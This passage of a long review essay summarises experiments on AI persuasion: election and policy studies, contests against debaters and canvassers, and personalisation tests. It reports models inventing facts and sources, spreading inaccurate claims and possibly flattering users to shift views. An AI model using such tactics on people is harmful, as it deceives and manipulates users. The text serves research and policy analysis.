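| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to the Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Large Llama told to make up facts, instead of just to use them | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

The third change did not make the models less persuasive, and the fourth did not make the large Llama more persuasive. Both should have happened if false claims were what persuaded people. The fourth test is weak, because a drop in accuracy of 2.5 percentage points adds only half a false claim to a conversation with 20 claims, which is too little to expect much effect. The researchers also found no sign, in any of the three experiments, that set-ups with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

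If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, listeners aren't catching the false ones, and someone who lacks good evidence can make up for it by inventing some.

### Voters in three elections

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

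*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the main results of experiments in the US, Canada and Poland. The US experiment, conducted two months before the election, had about 2,300 participants. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

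The difference between countries makes sense if much of the persuasion comes from facts. By September 2024, few facts about Trump were likely to be new to Americans. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work on human campaigns, which found that voters change their opinions more when they learn about candidates they know less well.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Canadians who had talked to the model for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who had talked to the model for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That figure overstates the effect of a single model, because it compares two groups that models had pushed in opposite directions. Compared with people's answers before the conversation, the model for Carney raised his support by 5.0 points. In the United States, the model for Harris raised her support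 by 2.1 points, and the model for Trump raised his by 1.4.

Talking to a model that took their side raised American voters' stated chance of voting by about 2.5 points. Most had already put their chance at 100 percent, so the increase came mainly from the others. The researchers did not check who voted.

About a third of the US effect remained more than a month later, according to a referee's summary in the peer review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result for policy issues. At that rate, a shift of 3.9 points would shrink to a little over one.

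In some conversations, the researchers told the model not to use facts or evidence, which Waldron reports made it far less persuasive. The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, the model arguing for Poilievre raised intentions to vote for him by 7.2 points with facts and 2.5 without, but barring facts made no significant difference for Carney or either Polish candidate. Forbidding facts may also make a model worse at conversation in general, which could explain part of the drop in persuasiveness.

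In all three countries, the models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. In the United States, the less accurate model was also the less persuasive one, which is another small piece of evidence against the idea that false claims persuade better. (Much else differs between Harris and Trump, of course.)

These accuracy scores come from an AI fact-checker that sometimes lowered scores for rhetoric as well as for false claims. It gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's integrity, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased". One of the journal's referees had asked whether such claims can be fact-checked at all. The accuracy gap between the two sides is probably real, because 12 other models showed it too, and a politically balanced group of ordinary people mostly agreed with the fact-checker.

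### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Whether a shift of a few points is large depends on what else a campaign could do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The experiments used proposals to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

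On immigration, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, models arguing against an increase lowered support for it by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used the result of an earlier study, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the participants and 9.7 before.

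These effects look bigger than those Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted people as supporters or not, so someone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counted as a full change. On a 0–100 scale, the same person might have moved by 20 points.

The comparison with the video also favors the models. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the model wrote 614 words, which take over two minutes to read, and the participant typed replies as well. The video may have changed opinions just as much per minute. An advertisement can also reach people who would never choose to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot. The result still shows that someone who agrees to a conversation will probably change their opinion more than someone who watches an advertisement, and that matters more as people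 take more of their questions to chatbots.

The seven models came from four companies. The ranking was fairly stable. The first experiment ran in August 2025 and the second in November. Effects are in percentage points.

| Company | Model in August | Immigration | Minimum wage | Model in November | Both issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
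| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

Claude came first each time, and Grok came last or nearly last. The order in between is uncertain. In November, for example, Claude's 6-point lead over Grok on the minimum wage is unlikely to be chance, but its 2-point lead over GPT-5 could be.

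Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They rely on an earlier study of theirs, in which an older Claude model was no more persuasive than advertisements. Their two later experiments can't confirm this conclusion, because the models always argued against the participant's existing belief in November but did not in August. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so Claude's results can be compared with it each time. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from about 3 points to about 7 between the two experiments, which fits their conclusion, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

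The two experiments also complicate the finding about facts, because the same fact-heavy prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues used made no difference on average. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points with a plain prompt to 11.0 with the fact-heavy one. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August.

To find out why, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest positive link with opinion change, and GPT-5 did this far more often with the plain prompt. Arguing against the participant was associated with smaller changes.

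Neither link is necessarily causal. A model is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once someone has started to agree, and more likely to argue with someone who is resisting. The result for the prompts is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. It suggests that the 27 percent gain applies to the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested in early 2025, not to models in general. Newer models may already use about as many facts as a listener can handle, so prompting them to use more could make the conversation feel like a lecture.

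### Influence without an instruction to persuade

The experiments described so far all used models that had been told to persuade. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot give it no such instruction. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. They encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner. A control group talked to the same models about travel.

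About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for general political questions, and 1.30 for questions about how companies should design chatbots. The first figure isn't comparable to the 9.4 points out of 100 in the British experiments, because it counts movement in either direction. If one person goes up by a point and another goes down by a point, the average is 1 even though overall opinion hasn't changed. It also includes the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. The net shifts were clearly different from those in the control group, but modest compared with those models produce when they try to persuade.

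To judge whether this influence was good, the researchers used deliberative polls as a standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then answers the poll again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had already run such polls on the same 65 proposals. If a conversation with a model moves people in the same direction as careful discussion does, that is some reason to think the model is informing them.

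Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The control group showed no such pattern, so chatting with an AI doesn't alone explain it.

The polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations with models left it about the same. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the control group could be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that models may be more likely than a room full of strangers to tell people what they want to hear.

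They also caution that the same result can be reached by different means. For example, a model could move people in the approved direction by flattering them. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned chatbots, a subject in which the companies that train the models have a stake.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but it changed their opinions about as much. So how much people enjoy talking to a model is evidently a poor guide to how much it influences them. The similarity also means that switching to another company's model wouldn't protect anyone from a slant that the models share.

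### Arguing back

People may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a model wrote the replies and argued for the opposite of the participant's initial opinion.

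Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance, which would give them little reason to argue with it. People who don't argue also don't rehearse their own reasons, and Tomaino thinks this leaves them more open to the other side.

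An earlier debate experiment had a similar result. Reason reports that people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed their opponent was human. However, the participants were guessing, and some might have guessed that their opponent was an AI because they found it convincing.

Labelling a model as an AI or a human doesn't always affect how persuasive it is. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a model argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that they held. It worked equally well whether researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human expert. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because people might be as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine, but more willing to contradict a stranger about when to go jogging. Conspiracy theories are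 also about facts, and good evidence may be equally persuasive whoever supplies it.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

Waldron notes that participants in both the British study and the election study knew they were talking to an AI. If Tomaino's result also applies to politics, some of the persuasion in those experiments happened because people didn't bother to argue, and a model that posed as a human would be slightly less persuasive.

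## Contests between models and human persuaders

A model that moves opinions by nine points may be no more persuasive than a person typing in the same chat window. Until 2025, most experiments that directly compared models with people found them about equally persuasive.

In April 2024 Anthropic tested written arguments of about 250 words on topics where few people had firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. Arguments by human writers moved readers the most, but Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, came close enough that the difference could be chance. The human writers weren't experts in persuasion, so the comparison favored the model. On the other hand, Claude's score was averaged over four prompts, and someone who wanted to persuade people would use only the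 best one. The best prompt let the model invent facts and sources, and it may have worked best because the model could supply more of them.

OpenAI compared its models with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), human raters scored replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, and a model's "percentile" was the probability that one of its replies outscored a random human reply. OpenAI's models reached about the 80th to 90th percentile, and the *o3 mini system card* gives the same range for a model released in early 2025. The company defined "clear superhuman performance" as anything above the 95th percentile, which is a low bar because one human reply in twenty also ranks that high. The raters also weren't the people who had posted the opinions, so the scores measure how persuasive a reply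 seemed to a bystander. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from new models, and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. One of them, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), was a quiz experiment that paid the human persuaders for success. The average difference between models and people was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). Chance would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the studies' results, so models were probably more persuasive than people in some set-ups and less persuasive in others.

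These studies don't clearly show which set-ups favour models. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message instead of a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect of the model, the format or the topic when they examined each separately, but when they analysed all three together, conversation was half a standard deviation ahead of single messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses differences of this kind to explain why newer studies find models outperforming people. Tadepalli may be right, but the combined analysis is weak support because it estimates six numbers from only twelve results. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that it is partly fitting noise.

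### Champion debaters and other opponents

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger contest between AI models and human persuaders with far more skill and preparation. They published the paper in June 2026 and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* when they revised it in November. The four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

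The first three experiments used ten statements about British policy, for example that the UK should keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched each of them with a human persuader, a model arguing for the same statement or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o talking about something non-political. They exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, which took a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a model.

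The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all using the fact-based prompt that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. The table lists their human opponents and gives effects in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
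| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the selected laypeople and the debaters, the payment per conversation depended on how well they did relative to the models.

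The selected laypeople came from a separate tournament, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks and the least persuasive were eliminated after each round. The researchers borrowed the idea from forecasting tournaments, where a few "superforecasters" consistently beat everyone else. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also voted on which policy statements to use, and every other group had to argue for the debaters' choices.

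The models' effect was about 13 points. Random members of the public achieved a little over a third of that, and the debaters nearly two thirds. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations on the job but did no better than the selected laypeople, which suggests that skill at talking to strangers in person doesn't carry over well to persuading them by text. The gap between random and selected laypeople is harder to interpret, because the selected group had more practice and better pay as well as, presumably, more talent.

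The models were more persuasive on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the statement, probably in part because those who already agreed could not move much further. In the first two experiments, participants talking to humans dropped out more often than the others, which could distort the comparison if those who left differed from those who stayed. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by making worst-case assumptions about the missing participants, and the models were still more persuasive.

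### Coaching the debaters

The models' 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on the models' average across three experiments. In the experiment the debaters took part in, the models led by 6.0 points. This gap is the better baseline for the next experiment, in which the researchers tried to close it.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, each marked with how much it had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Then they argued for the same policies again.

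The human persuaders wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, up from about 3 to about 4.6. But their persuasiveness increased by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance. The models were still 4.1 points more persuasive.

The interval leaves room for a gain of two points, so coaching may still help. But every debater who returned received coaching, so any gain can't be attributed to it. They were arguing for familiar policies a second time and might have improved a little anyway.

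### Slowing the models down

The researchers also tried to close the gap by handicapping the models. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, so over six replies they wrote about 1,760 words to the debaters' 320 or so. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that wrote about 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

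Getting models to write 51 words was surprisingly awkward, because some kept overshooting and others undershooting. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day. If *E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the data already collected, the new target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of the data. The target for the rest is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average to 51.

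With this handicap, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unhandicapped models did 4.2 points better than the handicapped ones. Because the researchers assigned the limits at random, this is strong evidence that the models' advantage came from how much and how fast they could write. If it had come from a better understanding of people or better phrasing, much of it should have survived in short messages. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, since both changed together.

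A model did as well as some of the best competitive debaters in the world, even when it wrote no more than they did. The debaters had spent about 16 hours on paid research beforehand and had practised against the model.

Hackenburg and colleagues think writing more matters because it lets a model include more facts. The handicap cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Participants found the handicapped AI more human-like, so seeming human can't have made the full version persuasive. Across the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

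That last figure is less conclusive than it looks because it rests on a handful of groups that differed in many other ways. The tie also counts against the simplest version of the theory, that only the number of claims matters. The handicapped models made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than 5, yet the two were equally persuasive. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing claims better or by explaining why they mattered to the other person.

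The accuracy of the claims varied widely between models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others much less.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, persuaders tried to get participants to donate to the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

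The model beat the canvassers by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or nearly 15 pence per person. The lead was 10.8 points in the June version of the paper, which is also clearly above zero.

The claim that the model was nearly three times as effective also comes from the June version, and Clark repeated it in *Import AI 462* under the heading "Superpersuasion". Relative to the control group, the model raised donations by 17.2 points and the canvassers by 6.4, but the canvassers' interval ran from 0 to 12.8 points. The ratio therefore means very little, and the difference in pence is much more reliable. If the canvassers' true effect was near the top of the interval, the model was less than twice as effective, and if it was near the bottom, the ratio could be ten or a hundred.

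Participants also rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotion or helping someone plan how to give. The researchers had told the model to use only one of them. The model may have been good at all seven, but people who enjoy a conversation also tend to rate it highly on everything.

The experiment is doubtful evidence about fundraising. Linch objects that the stakes were fractions of a pound and that the results may not generalise to real decisions about giving. By AppcoUK's figures, the team raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Those donors gave their own money, while participants in the experiment gave away part of a bonus they had only just received. The canvassers also had to type, which was unfamiliar to them, whereas text is the model's normal medium. Still, participants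 did give away real money, which is better evidence than a rating.

### How well "superhuman" fits

Tadepalli calls the best models superhuman at persuasion "on paper", though he finds no sign of a matching effect in the world. Linch reserves "superhuman" for a persuader that is meaningfully better, in several important respects, than the best humans at their own specialities, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person. He places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional across everything that persuaders do. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are direct evidence that this is too low for typed conversations with strangers, but they provide much less evidence about other kinds of persuasion.

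The restriction to text matters more than usual here because the models won by writing more. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so in 95 seconds a debater could have said about 240 words, compared with a model's 294. A model that spoke would have to slow down to be understood. Speech might remove most of the models' advantage in word count, although they would still have more facts available. The rules also slowed the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would be faster.

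The participants had also agreed to the conversation and were paid about £12 an hour. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had to get anyone to listen, which is much of a persuader's work. A 294-word message that works well in these experiments may work badly on someone who isn't paid to read it.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may be more open to someone they know and trust. Every persuader here was a stranger who had only one conversation. Sales staff, doctors and friends can try again later, as can a chatbot that someone uses every day, so longer contact could help either side.

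The effects of a single conversation also seem to fade. When the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, between four and a half and ten months after most of the conversations, the effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. People from the charity experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

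The first two experiments gave no sign that a few exceptional people can beat the models. The researchers estimated an effect for every human persuader, counting the coached debaters twice, which made 318 estimates. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 below the models. The method pulls each person's score towards their group's average, which is sensible when scores are noisy but also hides anyone exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 looked significantly better than the models, but about 16 would have done so by chance if all of them had been exactly as good as the models.

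Still, each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If the result of a conversation varies by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, an average over 18 conversations is typically off by about 3.5 points. A debater who was truly 3 points better than the models would then be hard to tell from one who was slightly worse. So although people who can match the models at this task are rare, the experiments can't show that there are none.

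Whether models persuade better than humans may hardly matter to a campaign. At the debaters' rates, a 14-minute conversation cost about £7 in wages and £8.50 in bonuses, and each debater could hold only one conversation at a time. A model that was only as persuasive as the debaters could hold thousands at once for pennies each.

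## Experiments that tell the model about the person

A campaign can't afford to have people write a separate message for every voter, but a model can do it for almost nothing. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much people differ in what persuades them.

Suppose a town wants support for a new bus service and has two arguments for it. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each argument would add to support in two groups of equal size.

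| Group | Cost argument | Climate argument |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | 3 |
| Homeowners | 4 | 5 |

If everyone gets the cost argument, support rises by 5 points on average. If each group gets the argument that suits it better, support rises by 5.5 points, so personalisation adds half a point. If the town mixes up the groups, support rises by only 3.5 points. If the cost argument worked better on both groups, knowing each person's group would add nothing.

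Experiments on personalisation reproduce these three cases. Researchers keep the task the same and give the model true details about the person, no details, or somebody else's details. Asking a model to tailor a message may also make the message livelier or more specific, so researchers compare true details with false ones to test whether the fit itself matters. But this comparison overstates the value of personalisation. In the table, true details beat false ones by 2 points, which is four times the gain over sending everyone the cost argument. A campaign deciding whether to collect personal data needs the comparison between true details and no details.

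### Advertisements matched to personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones. They had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements, for example one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated which one was more effective and took a personality test. The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extravert's advertisement. Openness and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness did not. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no clear difference.

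The researchers also asked people what they would pay for the phone, since someone can prefer an advertisement without wanting to buy the product. When participants saw several advertisements, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered about $33 more for the iPhone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. In a later, preregistered experiment with 320 people, each participant saw only one iPhone advertisement. People still rated it higher if it matched their personality, but the match had no detectable effect on the price they offered. This experiment is the better guide to real advertising, because participants couldn't compare versions and guess what was being tested.

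### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received details about the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and the others received none. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

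The table shows the odds of ending up with a rating closer to the opponent's side, relative to an ordinary debate between two people.

| Opponent | Had the six facts? | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | (baseline) | |
| Human | Yes | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 | No | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81% | +26% to +161% |

Salvi and colleagues also say that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time. This is the last result in another form, since 1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 0.644. It doesn't mean that 64 percent of people changed their minds.

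The bottom two rows don't establish that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 clearly beat humans with the facts and didn't without them, but the two intervals overlap a great deal, so the two versions of GPT-4 need a direct comparison. The original paper reported that this comparison was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the correct P value is 0.07. The estimated benefit is 49 percent higher odds, with an interval from −3 to +128 percent, and they no longer claim that this comparison establishes a benefit from personalisation.

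The difference between 0.04 and 0.07 is small, so the study still provides some evidence that the facts helped. That evidence is weak at either value, because each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. If the true benefit is as large as the estimate, the researchers would have needed about 350 debates per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information better than humans did. That claim requires the facts to have helped GPT-4 more than they helped humans, and a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference is borderline statistically significant. The humans also had only a few minutes to read the facts and work them into an argument.

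GPT-4 wrote in much the same style whether or not it had facts about the person. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised. For example, it might have brought up the cost of a uniform with someone who was out of work.

### Single messages fitted to demographics

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 more information about the person and found no clear benefit. Their two experiments, with 3,681 Americans in total, dealt with immigration and with teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a message that GPT-4 had written for the general public. Others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to them from a long list of details, including age, religion, income, occupation, home city and party, without mentioning any of those details. The treatments mostly moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did about as well as general ones.

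The study was large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 points, so a big benefit from tailoring is unlikely. But the researchers could easily have missed a one-third increase in the effect, from 3 points to 4.

They also had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence. The tailored and general messages differed in wording but made largely the same arguments, so in effect GPT-4 sent everybody the cost argument. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personalisation works by changing which issues come up. If so, it had little chance to work here.

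In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) added messages based on false details about the reader, and a little real money. In two experiments, 1,300 Americans each saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers had written posts for 24 groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some posts written for their own group, some for no particular group and some for the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see some posts meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

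In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts written for the wrong group raised less. In the second, the average personalised post received 13.7 percent of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for posts written for the wrong group. The gain over generic posts is about a quarter of a cent. Because donations to all six charities came from the same bonus, people may only have switched charities rather than given more.

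It is also doubtful that the model's tailoring produced this gain. The second experiment reused the model's posts from the first but used new human posts, and the people who wrote the personalised ones were addressing people like themselves. Participants rated the model's personalised and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but gave its posts tailored to the wrong group only 4.55. Ratings of the human posts hardly depended on the intended audience. The model seems to have tailored its posts more heavily than the humans did, which made them no more persuasive when the details were right and less persuasive when they were wrong. A campaign with unreliable personal data might therefore do better to use generic posts.

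### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Matz and colleagues found their clearest effects when they compared matched messages with mismatched ones, and the donation experiments suggest that some of that difference arises because a bad match makes a message less persuasive. Comparisons with a generic message show small effects or none, and most of the studies are too small to distinguish a small effect from no effect.

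*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) raises the possibility that personalisation helps more in a dialogue than in a single message. The GPT-4 debates fit this idea, but personal information added only 0.4 points in the much larger British experiments, which also used dialogue. Argyle and colleagues' results can't help settle the question, because they gave GPT-4 the personal details in all of their persuasive conversations.

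A likely reason for the small gain in Britain is that a model learns about the person during the conversation. A shopkeeper who says she depends on morning deliveries gives it more useful information for persuading her about a car ban than her age and party would. Demographic details are only a rough guide to what somebody thinks about a particular issue, and Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that information that is harder to obtain might have helped more.

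### Being told what someone believes, or finding out

What a person already believes and wants might be the most useful thing for a model to know. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of such mental states. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and somebody moves it to a box while she is away. A child can predict that she will look in the basket by keeping her belief apart from the truth, or just by applying the rule that people look where they last saw things. Because of that shortcut, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of finding out what is in someone's mind and planning how to change it, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

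The persuaders had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal had three effects, and the target didn't know four of these nine facts. Learning two of the four would lead the target to the persuader's proposal, while learning the other two would lead the target to a rival one. The persuader could win only by cherry-picking among true statements, revealing the first two facts and withholding the others.

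Guessing rarely works. Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of never mentioning a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts come up among the other seven. The product is highest at *n* = 6, where it is 7.5 percent.

The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in some games, and had to find out in the others. The table gives the percentage of games won by OpenAI's model o3 and by human persuaders.

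| Target | Persuader | Told | Had to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 65 | 6 |
| Bot | Human | 22 | 29 |
| People playing a role | o3 | 66 | 51 |
| People playing a role | Human | 35 | 34 |
| People with their own views | o3 | 94 | 43 |
| People with their own views | Human | 54 | 37 |

The bot followed its assigned preferences exactly and answered questions truthfully, but volunteered nothing. Against this bot, o3 was excellent when it had the information and no better than chance when it had to ask for it. It did ask, though less often than humans (4.7 times per game versus 6.1), but it then revealed more facts (5.3 versus 2.5). Revealing five of the nine facts at random avoids both harmful ones only one time in six.

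When the targets were people, o3 won about half the games without being told anything about them, even though it asked less than one question per game. Some people volunteered what they wanted, but this explains only a small part of its success. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the role-playing games where o3 wasn't told about the person, it would have won 2 percent against the bot instead of 51 percent. One reason for the gap is that people sometimes switched between two options that looked equally good to oblige the persuader, which the bot never did. Another is that people can be talked into caring about different things, while the bot's preferences were fixed.

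By far the largest benefit of personalisation in the studies described here is the rise from 43 to 94 percent among people with their own views, where the information was the person's survey answers on the issue itself. However, those percentages represent only 10 of 23 games and 17 of 18. The researchers also excluded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice did not fit their survey answers. This left the people whose answers predicted their choices, and a persuader would find the answers most useful with them. With looser exclusions, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

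The failure against the bot is also less damning than it looks. Moore and colleagues concede that the bot's canned replies may have confused o3, or that o3 may plan poorly several steps ahead. The model dates from April 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking questions before they argue.

### Choosing what someone sees

A model can also influence people without writing to them, by selecting what they see. Researchers have tested this with a four-step loop.

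1. Record the choices that people make.
2. Fit a model that predicts those choices.
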